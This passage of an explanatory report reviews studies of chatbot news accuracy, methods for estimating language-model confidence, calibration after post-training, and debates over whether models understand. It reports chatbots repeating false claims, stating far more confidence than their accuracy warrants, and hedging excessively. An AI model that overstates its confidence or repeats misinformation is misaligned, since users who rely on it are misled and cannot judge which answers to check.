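The headline result was that 45% of responses had at least one significant issue, but not all of these contained a falsehood. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 31% of responses had problems with sourcing, 20% with factual accuracy and 14% with missing context, and some had more than one. Including minor problems raises the total to 81%, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The 20%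 is the most relevant figure for a user who wants to know whether the content is true, while the sourcing figure matters more to someone who plans to check the answer through its links.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, and an EBU press release (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing. According to the full EBU and BBC report, the share of the assistants' responses with significant issues on the BBC's own questions had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier BBC study.

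The study is more than a year old, and the models behind all four assistants have changed since. No one seems to have repeated it by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from same-day reports by six regional BBC News services. The best systems got over 90% right when they could choose from a list of answers, even about events reported only hours before. When they had to write the answer themselves, their accuracy was 11% to 13% lower. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't usually supply a list of answers, so they can expect accuracy closer to the lower figure.

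Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of responses. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The study used more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained an error.

These figures count responses with at least one error, so a chatbot that writes longer answers would look worse even if each of its claims were just as reliable. If a typical response made 20 independent claims, a 30% chance of at least one error would mean that fewer than 2% of claims were wrong. Language models also did much of the grading, with experts' judgements as the standard, so some of the grades may be wrong.

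The ranking also differs from the one in AA-Omniscience, where a later Claude model has the highest accuracy. Different model versions may explain part of this, but recalling facts and reporting news are also different tasks. For a user who mainly wants news, tests on news are the better guide.

Questions that contain a falsehood are even harder. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on claims that are provably false. In its 2025 audit, the chatbots were wrong 35% of the time. They answered every prompt, whereas a year earlier they had declined some. The 35% rate applies to someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true, but not to ordinary questions.

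Models can give false answers even when correct information is available online. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake images and false claims in circulation, several gave misinformation both before and after the charity had published articles on those images and claims.

Answers can also change from day to day. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated rules or figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent over time, so a user who checked an answer last month cannot assume the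 same question will get an equally good answer today.

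## Can a language model tell its user how likely it is to be right?

Published error rates are averages, so a user who knows that a chatbot gets 13% of its answers to hard questions wrong still can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong. A confidence estimate for each answer would help. The four main ways to get one are to read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the model how confident it is, compare repeated answers to the same question, and train a predictor on graded answers. Each does better than chance on many tasks, but the errors a model repeats every time are the hardest to catch.

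### Probabilities of the answer tokens

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so this estimate costs almost nothing. On a multiple-choice test, software can read off the probability of the chosen letter. Longer answers need a correction for length, and a common one is the geometric mean:

*confidence* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The corrected number still depends partly on phrasing. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the tokens of "It is Paris" had probabilities of 36%, 99% and 98%, which gives a confidence of 70%. The one-word answer "Paris" makes the same claim but gets 40%. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that a closely related measure generally did not predict whether free-text answers were right, and was no more useful for better models.

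Asking the model a second question can avoid the phrasing problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability it assigned to "(A)". This probability was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% when the prompt contained no examples, but reasonably well calibrated when it contained 20 worked examples. Showing the model several of its own attempts at the question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

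Most chatbots do not display token probabilities, and the meaning of these probabilities can change with the settings. For example, the Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that, for one of these models, a higher answer probability predicted a right answer when reasoning was off but a wrong answer when it was on.

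### Verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence is a model's own statement of how likely its answer is to be correct, given as a probability or in words. A user can get it from any chatbot in a single reply by adding a request to the question, such as "give the probability that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100".

The confidence a model states is generated text like the rest of its answer, and nothing forces it to match how often the model is right. Kapoor and colleagues point out that models learn from human writing, and most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, the data company Scale found that OpenAI's o1 model stated an average confidence of 93% and was right 8% of the time. The later o3 stated 55% and was right 20% of the time, which is better but still far too confident.

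Hedges such as "probably" can also serve as a confidence estimate. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared token probabilities, stated numbers and hedged wording in 80 models on a multiple-choice test. Another language model rated how much doubt the wording conveyed. Hedged wording had the best calibration and discrimination. However, part of its success with small models had little to do with doubt, because the rater gave high uncertainty scores to replies that ignored the instructions, and many of those replies were wrong.

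### Agreement across repeated samples

If a model is guessing, it will probably guess differently next time. The best-known method built on this idea is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on questions about trivia, biology and arithmetic. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with the temperature above zero so that they can differ.
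2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers.

One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples is the question "What is the target of sotorasib?", a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes named a different mutation, G12D. Suppose five samples come out like this:

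| Sampled answer | Group |
|---|---|
| "KRAS G12C" | G12C |
| "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS." | G12C |
| "KRAS G12D" | G12D |
| "Sotorasib inhibits KRAS with the G12C mutation." | G12C |
| "The drug's target is KRAS G12D." | G12D |

The groups contain 0.6 and 0.4 of the answers, so the entropy is *H* = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits. If all five answers had meant G12C, the entropy would be 0. If software had counted each of the five wordings as a separate answer, the entropy would be 2.32 bits, the maximum for five samples. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score from 0 to 1, which is 0.42 in this example.

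Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.79 for telling wrong answers from right ones. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true or false scored 0.70. The models tested are now old.

The grouping step needs judgement. For example, the method counted it as disagreement when one sampled answer gave 1998 as the launch date of a television service and two gave 1 October 1998. Long answers also need extra steps. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

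A user can do a rough version of this method themselves by asking the model the question again in new conversations, which don't include its earlier answers. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same error. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors and say it doesn't help with consistent ones, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

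On some kinds of question, models often give the same wrong answer each time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on a test built around popular misconceptions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers were wrong when all samples agreed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that in repeated runs on hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran it in 28% of cases. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the options, since one model tended to avoid "D" regardless of its text.

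When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, its wrong answers are more likely to match each other. Althoubi had two Qwen3 models answer 1,171 problems eight times each, with reasoning on and off. When the smaller model got a mathematics problem wrong more than once, two of its wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten such comparisons. But it also made the models wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. Overall, then, agreement between a reasoning model's answers is not necessarily weaker evidence that they are right.

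Asking a different model can catch an error that one model keeps repeating. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that when one model repeated an error in generated code, other models usually did not make it. This may not hold for other tasks, since the image classifiers described earlier tended to make the same mistakes as each other.

### Predictors trained on graded answers

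The fourth method uses a classifier to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Developers grade the model's answers to many questions and train the classifier on the results. Its input is usually the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers the network computes while it processes the question and answer. For a new question, the classifier returns a probability that the model is right.

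Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, before it answered, whether it would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were right as the target. The results show the main weakness, which is distribution shift:

| Test questions | AUC after training on trivia only | AUC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
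| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Predicting a passage's last word | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The four training tasks included predicting last words but not the school mathematics problems, so the last row shows results on a new task in both columns. The predictor's discrimination remained good in arithmetic, but its calibration on new tasks was often poor.

A predictor of whether a language model's answer is right doesn't need a huge training set. Kapoor and colleagues found that about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the methods that need no training. For free-text answers, they also had to adjust the language model itself, because a small predictor attached to an unchanged model did not do well enough. They also found that a model could learn to predict whether other models' answers were right. A model that predicts its own accuracy well may therefore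 have learned only which questions and answers look doubtful, without having special access to its own knowledge.

A predictor trained on graded answers can learn to recognise errors that the model makes consistently. On the test of popular misconceptions, predictors that used the model's internal activity had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.92, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. An organisation that runs its own model and has a store of graded answers can build such a predictor, but an ordinary chatbot user can't.

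### Calibration before and after post-training

Early results suggested that post-training (the later training that makes a model helpful) worsens calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models with only the first stage of training were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt labelled the options with letters, though replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. After post-training, the probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same pattern a year later. The first-stage model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions, and post-training significantly worsened the match.

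Kadavath and colleagues partly repaired the damage with temperature scaling, the correction described earlier for classifiers. A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three different tests, but they warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that temperature scaling could not undo. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small first-stage model to correct the confidence of GPT-4o, which reduced its calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

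Later findings conflict. Nakkiran and colleagues, using the sampling method described earlier, found that post-trained models were often overconfident. When these models wrote out their reasoning, they were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems. Tao and colleagues studied the Qwen3 family and found the opposite of the early pattern. The post-trained versions had better calibration and discrimination than the first-stage versions on all three measures, and turning on reasoning improved the estimates further.

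The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Nakkiran and colleagues compared many answers to each question, while Tao and colleagues estimated confidence from a single reply. Two of Tao and colleagues' measures also require the model to follow an instruction to express its confidence, a skill that post-training teaches. Post-training can therefore improve a model's stated confidence while making its token probabilities less reliable.

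The reliability of a model's confidence also depends on its generation. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right. When GPT-3.5 gave its answers a similar probability, only 55% were right. Users can therefore learn little about whether to believe a model's confidence from the fact that it has been through post-training.

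### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose two perfectly calibrated models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 80%. Model B gives 80 of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 72 of those are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 40%, and 8 of those are right.

Suppose the user has time to check 20 answers and correct any errors. With Model A, the user has to pick at random and finds about 4 of the 20 errors. With Model B, the user checks the 20 answers marked 40% and finds 12. The user ends up with about 84 right answers from Model A and 92 from Model B, even though the models are equally accurate and equally well calibrated.

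### ConfidenceBench

The most direct recent test of verbalized confidence comes from ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and put them to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. There were 50 questions in each of four categories:

- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
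- **High-precision mathematics**, where one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- **Unknowable questions**, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each model gave an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 that it was correct, and the researchers calculated the model's Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875. The models' scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five were worse than the guesser's. The researchers conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate.

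The evidence for that conclusion is thinner than it sounds, because both models scored 0.103 and differed only in later decimal places. The guesser is also a strange standard. A guesser can state a low probability and usually be wrong, which the Brier score rewards. A model that is right about half of the time faces a harder task. A fairer comparison is with the score each model would have got by always stating its own overall accuracy *a*, which is *a*(1 − *a*):

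| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
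| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last five rows show the models that did worse than the guesser. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by stating its average accuracy every time. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether it was right. At the top of the table, Claude Opus 4.6 gained more from varying its confidence than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did, which supports the researchers' conclusion better than the tied scores do.

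Models with similar accuracy could also have quite different scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 69.0% of the time and scored 0.145, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69.4% of the time and scored 0.213. A user therefore can't take high accuracy as a sign that a model's stated confidence is useful.

The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. The questions are all multiple-choice and in English, and nobody outside the project can inspect them. All three companies have since released newer models. ConfidenceBench shows that some models could state useful probabilities on short questions by early 2026, but its scores don't apply to current products or to long answers.

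### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Later research looked at why reasoning models state such high confidence and whether training can change that. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three small models' answers to mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, and the stated values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

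Developers can train a model to state better numbers by rewarding it for them. One method gives each answer this reward:

*reward* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer gets a reward of −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.16 at 40%, so the model does better to state low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. But it learns only from the confidence numbers it writes during training. If it almost never writes "40%", it seldom receives the better reward, and training hardly changes how often it writes that number.

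When Wang and colleagues trained one model this way, its calibration error fell during training, but its discrimination did not improve. The trained model still chose its confidence from a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the final tests, however, its discrimination was better than the untrained model's, with an average AUC in mathematics of 0.82 compared with 0.72.

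To fix this, they first teach the model to use the whole scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the share is 40%, so right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. The targets still average 40%, which preserves calibration, and the gap between them trains the model to discriminate between right and wrong answers. They then train on equal numbers of answers for each target value, so that low confidence is no longer rare.

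When this step came before the reward training, the average calibration error on mathematics fell from 14.5% to 8.6%, and the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, the error fell from 31.2% to 18.2%, which is still large. Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. On general questions, the first step by itself nearly halved the original model's calibration error, from 46.9% to 25.5%, but lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.61.

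### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should express doubt. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Under the Spec, the model should express doubt when it matters for what the user will do, especially when an error could cause serious harm.

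The Model Spec doesn't assign points to these outcomes, but suppose they are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 in that order. A model that is right with probability *q* then scores highest on average if it answers plainly when *q* is above 91%, hedges when *q* is between 56% and 91%, and declines to answer below that. The boundaries would move if the points changed, for example because errors were more harmful. Whatever the points, the model can follow such a policy only if its estimate of *q* separates right answers from wrong ones.

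In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated, to admit when they don't know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also treats needless caveats as a fault.

The two documents also cover reliance on AI. Anthropic accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so a user who only wants working code doesn't need a lesson in programming. It compares trust in an AI system to trust in a doctor or an encyclopedia. Such trust is appropriate if the source is reliable and the trust would change if it weren't, which is close to this report's definition of appropriate reliance. Under OpenAI's rules, which focus on emotional reliance, the model should not encourage users to withdraw from other people.

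These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models can fall short. In the AA-Omniscience results described earlier, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers more often than it abstained.

### Does hedging make a model less useful?

People often object that a model which keeps expressing doubt is tiresome and wastes the user's time. Developers take this seriously, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists excessive hedging among the unwanted effects of the model's training.

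The objection is right about indiscriminate hedging. If Model A from the earlier example added "I may be wrong" to all 100 answers, the warning would be true but useless, because the user would have to check every answer or ignore the warning. If Model B hedged only on the 20 answers it marked 40%, the user could check those and accept the other 80, of which 90% are right.

Even when hedges are well placed, a user who discards every hedged answer can lose right ones, which is underreliance. Of Model B's 20 hedged answers, 8 are right and 12 are wrong. Discarding all 20 is worthwhile if an error does more than two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone looking for ideas may prefer to keep all 20, while someone copying figures into a contract should check the hedged ones or leave them out.

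## What does a system's type say about whether it understands?

Some people judge whether to rely on a language model by whether they think it understands, without looking at its error rates. One group argues that a model that only predicts the next word can't understand what it writes, so nobody should rely on it, and they would dismiss any confidence estimate from it in advance. Another group reads a knowledgeable-sounding answer and infers that the system understands the subject. Both conclusions depend on what "understands" means.

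### What "understands" would have to mean

For someone deciding whether to accept an output, the word could stand for any of these:

- *Right answers.* The system correctly answers the questions that people have tested it on.
- *Robust answers.* It goes on answering correctly when the wording changes or the case is new.
- *An internal model.* The network's internal numbers represent the subject, such as where each object in a story is, and the system uses them to answer.

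Robust answers matter most to users, because the system has seldom been tested on their questions. An internal model matters indirectly, because it is a reason to expect robust answers. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience. Reliance depends on functional understanding, so a user doesn't need to settle whether a language model experiences anything.

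A system can give right answers that aren't robust, as research on theory of mind (the ability to track what others believe) shows. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews the experiments. In a typical test, a character puts an object somewhere, somebody moves it while the character is away, and the child or model has to say where the character will look for it. GPT-4 did well on published tests, but its training text probably included them. Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new tests, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

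Ullman made small changes to theory-of-mind tests so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and in the changed version the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests but failed the changed ones. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag implies. The weakness lay partly in what the models had learned about bags, so deciding whether they "have" a theory of mind would not have told a user which stories the models were likely to get wrong.

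Newer results vary just as much. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model identified characters' mental states correctly 99.4% of the time on one test, but predicted or judged their behaviour correctly only 27.5% of the time. On another test, no model's scores for the two skills differed by more than 8.5 percentage points.

### The argument from type

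Written out in full, the sceptical argument has four premises:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict the next word.
2. A system that learns only to predict the next word learns only which words tend to go together.
3. Knowing which words go together is not the same as understanding what they are about.
4. Nobody should rely on a system for a subject it doesn't understand.

It follows that nobody should rely on a language model for anything.

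The first premise leaves out the later stages of training and the tools that many products add. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

The weakest step is the claim that training for prediction can teach only which words go together. Training penalises bad predictions but doesn't specify how the network should make good ones. Suppose a text contains "351 × 373 =" and the product appears nowhere else in the training data. A system that had stored only word frequencies would have to spread its probability over many six-digit numbers, while one that had learned to multiply could give nearly all of its probability to 130,923. The training penalty therefore favours learning to multiply if the network can, but only a test can show whether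 it did.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a parallel from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds each year, do better on spatial memory tasks than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. Natural selection favors only what helps animals survive and reproduce, but a real skill such as spatial memory can be the best way to do that.

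It can also be reasonable to rely on a system that doesn't understand its subject. Hardly anyone thinks the skin-lesion classifier understands cancer, but a low error rate on similar lesions can justify relying on it.

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) make the best-known case that a language model has only word statistics. They argue that language pairs forms (the words on the page) with meanings, and that the training data contains only forms. They also argue that a language model, unlike a human writer, has nothing to communicate and no idea of what its readers know. They conclude that it stitches together sequences of words according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". As evidence, they cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language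 understanding and found that models had been relying on them.

Patients rely on a doctor's advice partly because the doctor is accountable for it. Bender and colleagues suggest asking whether a system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. If neither is, the reader lacks one of the usual reasons to believe that output.

The conclusion that a language model cannot have a model of the world is harder to defend. Most of the training text is people writing about real things, so its patterns carry information about those things, as the multiplication example shows. Many current models also learn from images. Lin points out that Bender and colleagues made the parrot claim as one part of a wider critique of the scale, data sources and social harms of language models, and that it became a general theory when other people repeated it as a slogan.

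*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) is more mildly sceptical. It compares a language model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and fits new problems to the same format. This comparison is more useful for deciding whether to rely on an answer, because it implies that the model should do well on familiar kinds of problem and worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting errors from the training task

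McCoy and colleagues tested this idea experimentally. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should make more errors when a task is rare in that text, when the right answer is improbable and, to a lesser degree, when the input is improbable. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where probability should be irrelevant.

Their reasoning about improbable answers uses Bayes' rule:

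*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. When a person decodes a cipher, only one output fits, so it doesn't matter how common it is. But a model's estimate of the fit may be imprecise. Suppose it gives the right word a fit of 0.9 and a wrong word a fit of 0.01, but the wrong word is 1,000 times as common. Multiplying fit by relative frequency then gives the wrong word a higher score, 10 compared with 0.9.

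The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4's accuracy included these contrasts:

| Task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The right answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The right answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | The variant of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

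GPT-4's errors often looked like ordinary text, so a reader who judged by fluency could miss them. When it had to decode a sentence by shifting each letter back 13 places, the most common shift for this type of cipher, it correctly wrote "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it wrongly wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

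McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that any are impossible. They tested this again in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), using OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained specifically to reason before answering. It did far better on rare tasks than earlier models, and at first seemed to do as well on them as on common ones, but a difference reappeared when the tasks got harder. For example, o1 sorted lists of words that all began with "i" more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also still had trouble with improbable answers. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% when the answers were the least probable sentences to 92% when they were the most probable.

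These models are old, and the percentages don't apply to current ones. The approach is valuable because it predicted the direction of the errors in advance, and the prediction held for a model with quite different training.

### Potemkin understanding

When a student defines a concept correctly, a teacher usually infers that the student can also use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the same inference works for models. An exam can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it may pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding,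 after the fake villages of Russian legend.

They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, it then had to use the concept in three ways:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
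| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The columns differ in the first row because the researchers doubled that task's error rate. Guessing would be right half the time on the task, so doubling makes a rate of 1 equivalent to chance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reasonably objects that the doubling makes the result look worse to a casual reader. But the critique then halves all three rates, although the researchers had doubled only the first.

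Its better objection is that the study has no human comparison. Students, too, memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they didn't measure how often people fail on the same tasks. The results show that these models' correct definitions were weak evidence of correct use, but they don't show how much weaker that evidence is than a correct definition from a person.

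In a further test, which needed no human comparison, the researchers asked each model to write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later asked it which it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in under 2%. DeepSeek's reasoning model also contradicted itself less often than its ordinary one (2% against about 7%), but it was no better overall at using concepts it had defined, and it was worse at editing. Self-consistency is therefore not enough to show that a model has a concept right.

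As Mancoridis and colleagues say, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. But we can't infer from that score how well the model will use the same knowledge in other ways.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also look for an internal model directly. Keller and Eisenmann review findings of artificial neurons that respond to specific concepts, and of circuits (groups of connected components) that carry out multi-step reasoning. These findings count against the claim that language models learn only which words go together.

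Internal structure does not guarantee right answers, though. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model, medical cases written by doctors, some of them hazardous. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, but the model's own written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. (The study reports a gap of 53 points, which subtracts a detection rate from an AUC, so the size of the gap means little.)

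*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a test of social bias, where the right answer to about half of the questions is "undetermined". Llama 3.1 8B chose that answer at most 27% of the time and answered 60% to 68% of the questions correctly. Classifiers applied to its internal activity were right on 78% to 89%. The gap in accuracy was much smaller on tests of factual knowledge.

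Some of the classifiers' skill may come from their own training on labelled cases. Even if none of it does, the results show that a network can contain useful information that doesn't reach its answer, which is all the user sees.

### Proofs of open problems

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, that month. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, and therefore intractable if P ≠ NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

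In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s, as Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

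Nobody had proved these statements before, so the models had no proof to copy. Anyone who argues from type that such systems can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written must now explain these results. A sceptic can still deny that the models understand mathematics as a mathematician does, but that denial is no longer a reason to expect them to fail at new and difficult mathematics.

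The proofs are weaker evidence about the next answer a user receives. Each released proof is a successful attempt, and it doesn't show how many others failed. Readers also don't have to trust the model that wrote these proofs, because they come in versions for Lean, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Lin makes a related point about systems that combine a language model with an automatic evaluator. One of them, AlphaEvolve, worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solutions to most and improved on several. Its new results came from a search that the evaluator guided, an approach that works best when software can score each attempt. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such checker. A model that is good at mathematics also can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that is missing from its training data.

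### Generating and choosing

People can usually recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that generative models, unlike people, can produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. The researchers tested this in two ways.

In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did two versions of each task from 13 language datasets. In one version they wrote an answer, such as the next line of a conversation, and in the other they chose the best answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. The gap was wider when the wrong options were harder to rule out. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of a news article, its accuracy was 100% if the wrong options were obviously wrong and 19% if they were subtly wrong, while people's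 accuracy fell much less.

Researchers also questioned models about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. People answered such questions more accurately than the models did.

The comparison with people has weaknesses. The human "writing" scores came from reference answers already in the datasets, so different people did the writing and the choosing. The researchers also assumed, without testing, that people can answer questions about their own writing. In the image experiments, one system made the pictures and others judged them, so the results provide little evidence about any single system.

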